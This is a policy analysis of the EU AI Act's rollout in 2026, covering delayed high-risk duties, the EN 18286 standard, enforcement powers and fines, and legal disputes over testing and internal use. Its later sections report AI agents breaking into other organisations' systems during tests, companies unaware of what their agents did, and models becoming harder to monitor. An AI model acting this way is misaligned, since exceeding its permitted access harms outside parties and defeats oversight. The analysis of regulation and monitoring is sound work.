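The EU dealt with the problem through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems beyond their original start date of 2 August 2026. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026, although the Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

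The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

In the preamble, the European Union attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products. The original date might therefore have been unworkable even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

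The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again, and companies will then have to show in some other way that they comply. The preamble says the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but the regulation sets no consequence for a further delay.

The postponement also exempts products that reach the market before the new dates, as long as their design does not change significantly. For example, a company that starts selling an applicant-ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling it after December without meeting the new requirements. Software changes often, so many companies may lose this exemption fairly soon, but those with stable products could keep it for years.

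In a change that affects GPAI models, the amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity", on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. This settles the debate over whether approval could make the Code of Practice binding on companies that had not signed it.

### What EN 18286 asks of a company

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that providers who follow it will have a presumption of conformity with that article. Article 17 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the standard mainly helps companies prepare.

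CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, shows what such a quality management system involves, although the final text may differ in places. It defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ordinary quality management, the term also covers what customers want. A fast, cheap hiring system that treats applicants unfairly might please a customer, but its quality would be poor under this definition.

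A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would begin by listing the AI systems its procedures cover and the legal requirements for each. It would then write a compliance strategy that states how it will meet each requirement, whether through a cited standard, common specifications or another method. If it uses its own method, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the method works.

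The firm's top management must set a quality policy, provide enough staff and money, and decide who is responsible for what. One role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that reduce risk. The firm can outsource tasks but remains responsible for them.

The engineers then turn the legal requirements into testable features. For example, the Act requires human oversight, so the firm might specify that a recruiter can see and overrule every rejection. The engineers must write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for an acceptable result, and finish validating the system before it goes on sale. The firm also needs procedures for handling data, from collection to deletion.

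If the firm builds its software on another company's language model, it must also set criteria for choosing the supplier, check that the model meets its requirements and keep records of the checks. These duties could put some indirect pressure on GPAI developers, because their customers will want detailed answers from them. However, a small firm has little bargaining power over a leading AI developer and may have to accept whatever documents it receives.

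After the sale, the firm must monitor the system, report serious incidents and correct faults. It must review its procedures at planned intervals, and again if an incident investigation finds them inadequate.

An auditor could check most of this from documents, including whether the firm had a test plan that set a limit. But the draft lets the firm choose the limit. One firm might accept a difference of two percentage points between the rates at which its software recommends men and women, while another accepted ten, and both could meet the procedural requirements. Some provisions are also only recommendations, such as considering whether to consult people the system may affect.

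EN 18286 relies on other standards for much of its substance. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other subjects, but none was finished as of October 2026. In the draft, the presumption of conformity for the risk management part of Article 17 applies only if the company's risk management system complies with Article 9. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove, without a cited standard, that it manages risks as the Act requires.

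### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the two texts have different aims and define risk differently. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives. In the draft of EN 18286, risk is the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health or rights. A ranking tool that rejects qualified women may do little damage to its maker's objectives if nobody notices, but the harm to the women still counts under EN 18286.

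Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compare the two in slides for BSI, a standards and certification company. The main differences are these:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor examines | How an organisation governs its AI | Whether its procedures keep each AI system in line with the AI Act |
| Scope | The organisation and its management system | A defined set of AI systems |
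| Data management | Controls that the organisation can select | Required procedures |
| After release | Review of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system and reports of serious incidents |
| Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | None | Yes, for Article 17 |

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have to start again. Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap on leadership, planning, staff and documents. The company would mostly need to add checks on individual products, such as tests before release and technical documentation. BSI sells certification, so it benefits when companies adopt more standards, but the Commission had also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough.

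GPAI developers could also use parts of EN 18286 to organise their work, but this would not give them a presumption that they had met their duties under Article 55. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for companies without high-risk systems, an auditor could assess about 47% of the clauses as they stand and another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so lose their purpose because they depend on duties these companies do not have.

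### No standards for general-purpose models

The Commission points GPAI developers to the Code of Practice instead of a standard. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only to help companies whose high-risk systems must also meet other EU product laws.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. At that pace, even if the Commission requested GPAI standards in January 2027, the first would not gain legal effect until June 2030. JTC 21 might work faster with experience, but dangerous capabilities are a harder subject than quality management.

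The science probably does not yet support a full set of standards. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests that can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A hacking test on an AI model cannot easily meet that requirement, because its result depends on the testers. If a standard fixed the test conditions, developers could train their models for the test, while attackers could still use better tools.

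A weak standard could be worse than none, because a developer that meets a cited standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Suppose a hacking test became a cited standard in 2028 and new tools made it far too easy to pass a year later. A developer whose model passed would still be presumed to comply. The Commission would have to prove that the developer had breached the law anyway, or go through the process of restricting or withdrawing the citation.

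A committee could now write standards that do not depend on measuring dangerous capabilities, covering how to protect model weights, what an incident report should contain and how to document a test so that others can repeat it. The Code already has fairly precise provisions on each. EN 18286 shows that experts can agree on procedures without agreeing on a universal pass mark.

Standards for security, incidents and documentation would not settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. A company could document its tests perfectly and still accept too much risk. But these standards would make companies' results easier to compare, which would help experts develop better tests. Starting with them therefore seems more sensible than waiting until the whole field is ready.

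### The dispute over who writes the standards

The experts who write a harmonised standard settle many practical questions that the legislators left open. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that this work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name the clients they represent, and open up minutes and working documents.

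Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about industry dominance. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not whom the expert works for. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other.

The Commission replied that it had no official statistics. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint because the reply does not give the number of experts who answered, and "independents" could include consultants with clients in the AI industry.

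Counting participants would not show how much influence each has over the standards, because some can afford to do much more than others. A large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years. Groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have said that the length and cost of the process make it hard for them to take part.

The EU offsets some of these costs. It gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. Some of these groups also have influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

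The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument for letting those companies take part, but not for withholding from the public which experts they employ.

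### The Ombudsman's decision and access to the texts

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

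The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not show that the committee is balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. The Commission can use its requests and funding to encourage them to be more open, but the decision does not require them to name their experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory also relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and described how closely the Commission must monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law because of their legal effects.

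The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after citing them in the Official Journal. It argues that until then a standard has no legal effect and the ruling does not cover it. It takes the same view of drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, and adds that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members.

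On this reading, anyone has been able to ask the Commission for EN 18286 since October 2026. This helps small companies that have to follow the standard, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to change it. During the comment period, DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft in Germany, while the Greek standards body had the full text on its website.

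## From August 2026: the EU's enforcement powers and their first use

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet, so the AI Office has to enforce the AI Act's broad wording directly, with the Code of Practice as its main guide. For the first year the Office depended on providers' cooperation. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

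### From a request for information to a recall

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the Act already requires, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false answer. A provider may have its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write.

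Evaluating a model requires a stronger reason, and the European Commission's *Article 92* gives two. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the company's documents and answers were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Act's group of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

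The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand: a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and the ability to change its state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a company could otherwise watch the tests and fix only the weaknesses being tested.

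The Commission can then "request" measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The word sounds mild, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. It may ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all GPAI providers and the duty to appoint an EU representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
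- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The first item leaves out Article 55, which sets the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order a better safeguard against a dangerous ability. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission may be able to take a model off the market more quickly than it can make the provider improve a filter. A court would probably still expect it to try the milder measure first, because EU law requires its actions to be proportionate.

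Suppose Brightwater, the fictional developer of Tern, states in its final incident report in February 2028 that the repaired filter stops 97% of attacks, and the AI Office doubts the figure. The Office requests the test records, which cover only a few dozen attempts. It consults the Board, obtains access to Tern and appoints outside experts, who get past the filter in 30% of their attempts. The Commission could then require a stronger filter. Brightwater might instead offer to limit Tern to vetted security firms until the filter is stronger. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case, and it can reopen the case if Brightwater breaks the commitment.

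In an emergency the Commission can act sooner. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures. A company that had to cancel a launch might therefore argue in court that the Commission could not give itself this power in an implementing act.

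### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For two companies, the calculation is:

- With a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the maximum is €600 million.
- With a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller a company's turnover, the larger the fixed amount is relative to it. It is 5% of turnover for the company with €300 million, and one and a half times the turnover of a start-up with €10 million. The Act's penalties for AI systems cap a small firm's fine at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, but Article 101 has no such rule for small model developers. They have to rely on its general requirement that fines be proportionate.

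Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion in 2026 to €30 billion in 2027, a fine imposed in December 2027 could not exceed €300 million, or 1% of the developer's 2027 turnover.

Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that the 7% maximum fine cited in some press reports, or €35 million, applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. A model developer could face it only for an AI system that breaks one of those bans, not for neglecting its duties for the model.

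The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that took proper care and still misjudged a risk could escape a fine. The Commission could still order it to fix the problem under Article 93, which does not require fault.

### What protects the provider

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets blacked out. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full file on its behalf. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that, for other measures, model providers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's rules on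 product inspections.

A fined company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. If a developer skipped a required evaluation in October 2026 and the Commission requested information about it in 2030, the Commission could still fine the developer in 2034.

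A provider may also object to the experts whom the European Commission appoints to test its model. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with that or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but few organisations have the right skills, and some of them, including METR and Apollo Research, have just signed agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic that now count against them. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between the most experienced testers and the most independent ones.

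### Wider powers over products than over models

Until the 2026 amendment, national authorities were to supervise most AI systems. The amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

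ChatGPT comes under the AI Office because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. If a Spanish travel agency builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the Spanish authorities supervise the agency. There are exceptions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, for critical infrastructure, and for certain systems used by police, border authorities, banks and courts. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must decide within four months whether to act.

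The AI Office has powers over these systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must also publish its non-compliance decisions and name the company. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board of fines on model providers, but it does not require publication.

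This division is odd, since the most serious dangers come from the models. It may matter less in practice, because the amendment allows the AI Office to use what it learns in an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act. If officials inspected a developer's Dublin office about its chatbot, they could apparently use the records they found there in a case about the model. But they might not find much if the company trains and tests its models in California.

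For now, the wider remit mainly concerns labelling and banned practices, because the duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

### How the AI Office could discover a breach

The AI Office gets most of its information from the companies it supervises, through notifications, incident reports and the documents that signatories of the Code submit. It needs other sources to discover what a company has left out.

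The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts first met shortly before enforcement began. Its members can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf. The European Commission announced that the Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI, as its lead scientific adviser. His job includes supporting model testing.

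Three confidential channels for reports and complaints opened at about the same time. Anyone can report a suspected breach by an AI system under the Office's supervision. People who work with a provider of AI systems or models can use the whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use the third channel, and they have a legal right to complain about the model's provider. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

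Those business customers may be a useful source. A company that runs a model millions of times a day can notice that a new version has started to ignore instructions well before EU officials do. But it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

The Office also needs staff to follow up on what it hears. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. If the duties on systemic risk apply to 5 to 15 companies, as the Code's drafters assumed, it has roughly three to eight safety staff per company, compared with the six people METR has placed at Anthropic alone.

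Reports differ on how certain the EU AI Office's 38 additional posts are. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes the 38 people as already part of the expansion. According to Soares, the Commission has only proposed the posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably right. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, considers even the projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the whole Office employed in July.

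### The first requests, August 2026

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

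The requests covered two subjects. On safety and security, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received these questions. Others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

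On copyright, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered its informal enquiries. Euractiv and Mondaq both tie this number to copyright, though some later reports give it for the safety questions. The number of companies that received safety questions is not public. The Commission has not named any recipient, but Chinese companies were among them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). No leading Chinese developer has signed the Code, so without writing to them the AI Office would know little about how they comply.

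Training summaries were an easy place to start because a missing one is easy to spot. But a missing summary is not always a breach, because some of the 30 may have only older models, whose deadline is August 2027.

Mätzler writes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that. The title could mislead a recipient, because under the new rules for AI systems a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false information. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, so they must supply what the Commission asks for. Euractiv reports, however, that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine.

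By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. By early December no evaluation, order or fine had become public. A confidential evaluation could be under way, but nothing suggests that one is.

### The argument over how hard to enforce

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the AI Office's technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice". The Office reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not sufficient. It had held such discussions since August 2025 and planned to intensify them.

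There are good reasons to favour discussion over formal enforcement. The companies know their models better than the AI Office does, and an engineer may explain a weak test more openly in a meeting than a lawyer would in a formal reply. Discussion can lead to a better safeguard within weeks, while a contested fine could spend years in court. Because words such as "adequate" are still undefined, the Commission could also lose an early case and make later ones harder to win.

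Researchers and civil society groups wanted a firmer start. In an open letter in July 2026, they urged the Commission's leaders to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules would lose credibility if penalties were never used. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, but not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible warning of them.

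The copyright requests give the letter some support. After a year of friendly contact, more than 30 companies had either not published a short public document or not replied to the Office's enquiries. If dialogue could not get them to do this, it may not get companies to run expensive safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell what the safety discussions have achieved because they are confidential.

A formal request under Article 91 also has the advantage that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. It is less clear that the Commission could do so for a misleading remark in an informal meeting. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because they were already talking to the Commission. Those companies may have told the Office more, but with less risk of a fine if what they said was misleading.

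A second open letter, in November, addressed this reliance on companies' own statements. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent it to EU leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the three organisations argue that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations" and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also call on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

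The point about verification is the stronger of the two. A developer estimates its own training compute, chooses its own tests and reports its own scores. The Commission already has the legal power to check all three. It could compare a compute estimate with records of the chips a company rented, or repeat a hacking test on the model. It lacks the staff to do this often. But even one evaluation of a leading model, unlike a quick fine for a late document, would show whether a company's report matched what independent testers found and give the Commission evidence to defend a later order in court.

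Companies also have concerns about such checks. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights becomes another target for thieves, so developers have reason to worry about how well outside experts would protect the weights. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, but it sets no minimum level of security comparable to the Code's.

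Industry views on enforcement differ. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, shortly before the powers took effect, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager at the technology company Span, doubted that the law would bring major change and thought that awareness of how AI tools handle data might matter more, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

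### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that the AI Office would have to investigate are American, and the US government objects to EU penalties on them. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The maximum fine under the AI Act for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would be about the same, at €900 million.

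The Commission still sent its requests the following month, including some to developers of the most advanced models. This is weak evidence that it can resist pressure, because answering questions is a small burden for a company and the Commission did not name the recipients publicly. Publicly fining an American developer would be a much harder decision.

In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time.

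Besides trade threats, Europe's dependence on American software could make the Commission hesitate. European companies and public bodies rely heavily on this software, and many have built their own products on American models. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw its best model, those customers would lose access to it, some of them overnight. A fine or a binding commitment to fix the model would leave it available, so the Commission has its own reasons to prefer either one to a recall.

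## Autumn 2026: the dispute over whether the Act covers testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, also during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that Google reported a similar case in September. The AI Office wants to know what went wrong, but the AI Act excludes much research and testing, and some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents.

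### From voluntary briefings to formal questions

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

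Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview as recipients of requests. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent these companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. On 9 October, it held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

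It is unclear whether the requests reported in October were new. Like the August requests, they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked both companies in October about the incidents.

The AI Office sent further questions, specifically about the incidents, on 6 November. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary.

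Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. This is a weakness in the reporting rules as well as in the companies' monitoring, because the deadlines in the Code of Practice start when a company learns of its model's involvement, so an escape that nobody notices never triggers them.

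### The case that the Act does not apply

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models and systems that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(8) is more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic because they develop models mainly to sell access to them.

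Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts questioned the Act's reach in October because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Other parts of the Act support their doubts. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes research models and prototypes before release, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the EU market. According to recital 97 in the preamble, the duties for GPAI models apply once they are on the market.

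A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This position makes practical sense, because a company suffers the same damage when a model breaks into its systems whether or not the model is on sale. But it has little basis in the text of the Act. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it for use in the course of business, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

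The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover tests under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out, and this exception might help the Commission. However, the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition describes a planned trial, such as trying out a hiring tool at a real company, and fits an accidental escape poorly.

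The difficulty comes partly from the Act's design. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumption that people can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it. The legislators had little reason to think about a model that could harm outsiders before its developer had decided whether to release it.

### The case that it does apply

The Commission has a stronger argument if it treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk rather than a failure of testing. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. They expected formal proceedings to begin in December 2026 or January 2027.

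Article 55 supports this approach because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If the Act did not apply before release, the word "development" would add very little. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk also usually arises before release. In July, Virkkunen stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

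The Code of Practice is more explicit than the Act. Its signatories agree to assess and mitigate risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it cannot extend the scope of the Act.

Lawyers who favour a narrow scope can accept that Article 55 covers development and still argue that the duty begins only once a company has released the model. On that reading, a company that releases a model must be able to show that it dealt with the risks during development, but a company that never releases its model has no such duty, however dangerous the model is.

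### Models that companies use but do not release

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary first posted in December 2025, Pistillo (2026) calls it an open question whether a company can avoid the Act by using a model only in-house, but concludes that the Act can cover most models used this way. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to what they keep in-house.

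Pistillo's argument starts with AI systems. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding assistant therefore appears to have put it into service.

This alone would achieve little, because most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses. The systemic-risk duties depend on the model inside the assistant, and for models Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service.

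Pistillo closes this gap with recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model unless software connects it to files, tools and computing power. Almost every model that a company uses seriously in-house would therefore count as being on the market.

The argument depends heavily on a recital. As Pistillo notes, the EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals can help to interpret a provision but cannot override it. A court might conclude that the legislators deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models.

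Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if a company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would apply to a model that only books meeting rooms, but probably not to one that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products. The company could argue, however, that its engineers would manage without the model.

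Pistillo also considers the more direct argument that "placing on the market" includes making a model available within the provider's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines lend this some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading stretches ordinary language and would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

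A company might instead call its in-house model a research tool and try to rely on Article 2(6)'s exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow because it uses the words "specifically" and "sole", and because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction. It defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work on scaling up production as product research.

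Applied to AI, the comparison would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that searches for ways to make the company's chips train its next product faster. Pistillo admits that the line is blurred. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later.

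### Three situations at one company

Suppose that in 2028 Brightwater, the fictional developer of Tern, trains a more capable model called Heron from scratch and plans to sell it in Europe.

Brightwater tests Heron's hacking skills before anyone at the company uses it for work, and during the test Heron gets into the network of a Belgian logistics firm. The lawyers' case is strongest here, because Article 2(8) expressly excludes testing before release. The Commission could cite the reference to development in Article 55, but it would have to explain why a duty to assess risk still applies when the activity that created the risk is excluded.

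If Brightwater later released Heron, the AI Office could then ask what the company had learned from the break-in and whether its Model Report took account of it. If Brightwater abandoned Heron after the incident, the Office might have nothing to enforce, although Belgian law on hacking and damages could still apply.

The outcome would also be different if Heron were a new version of Tern. Because the Commission counts everything from the same main training run as one model, it could argue that Heron was already on the market, even though no customer had access to the new version.

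Now suppose the model under test was Tern itself, which has been on sale since September 2027. Brightwater could no longer rely on Article 2(8), because that exclusion ends when the model reaches the market. Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate Tern, and it would be strange if the Act required tests but did not apply to a company that ran them recklessly. Brightwater's best remaining defence would be that it had altered a copy of Tern purely for scientific study, but it would have to show that the work had no commercial purpose.

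The Commission would still have to prove an infringement, and a fine requires intent or negligence. A break-in shows that a safeguard failed, but it does not show that the company neglected its duties. Article 55 also concerns systemic risk at EU level, so a single intrusion into an American firm's network might not be enough. The intrusion would be useful evidence if it showed that a model on sale across Europe could defeat the company's controls.

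This is probably why the Commission wanted to know which models had caused the summer's incidents. The research exclusion is a weak defence if the model was already on sale in the EU when it was tested. Otherwise, the Commission has to show that the Act applies anyway, which is much harder.

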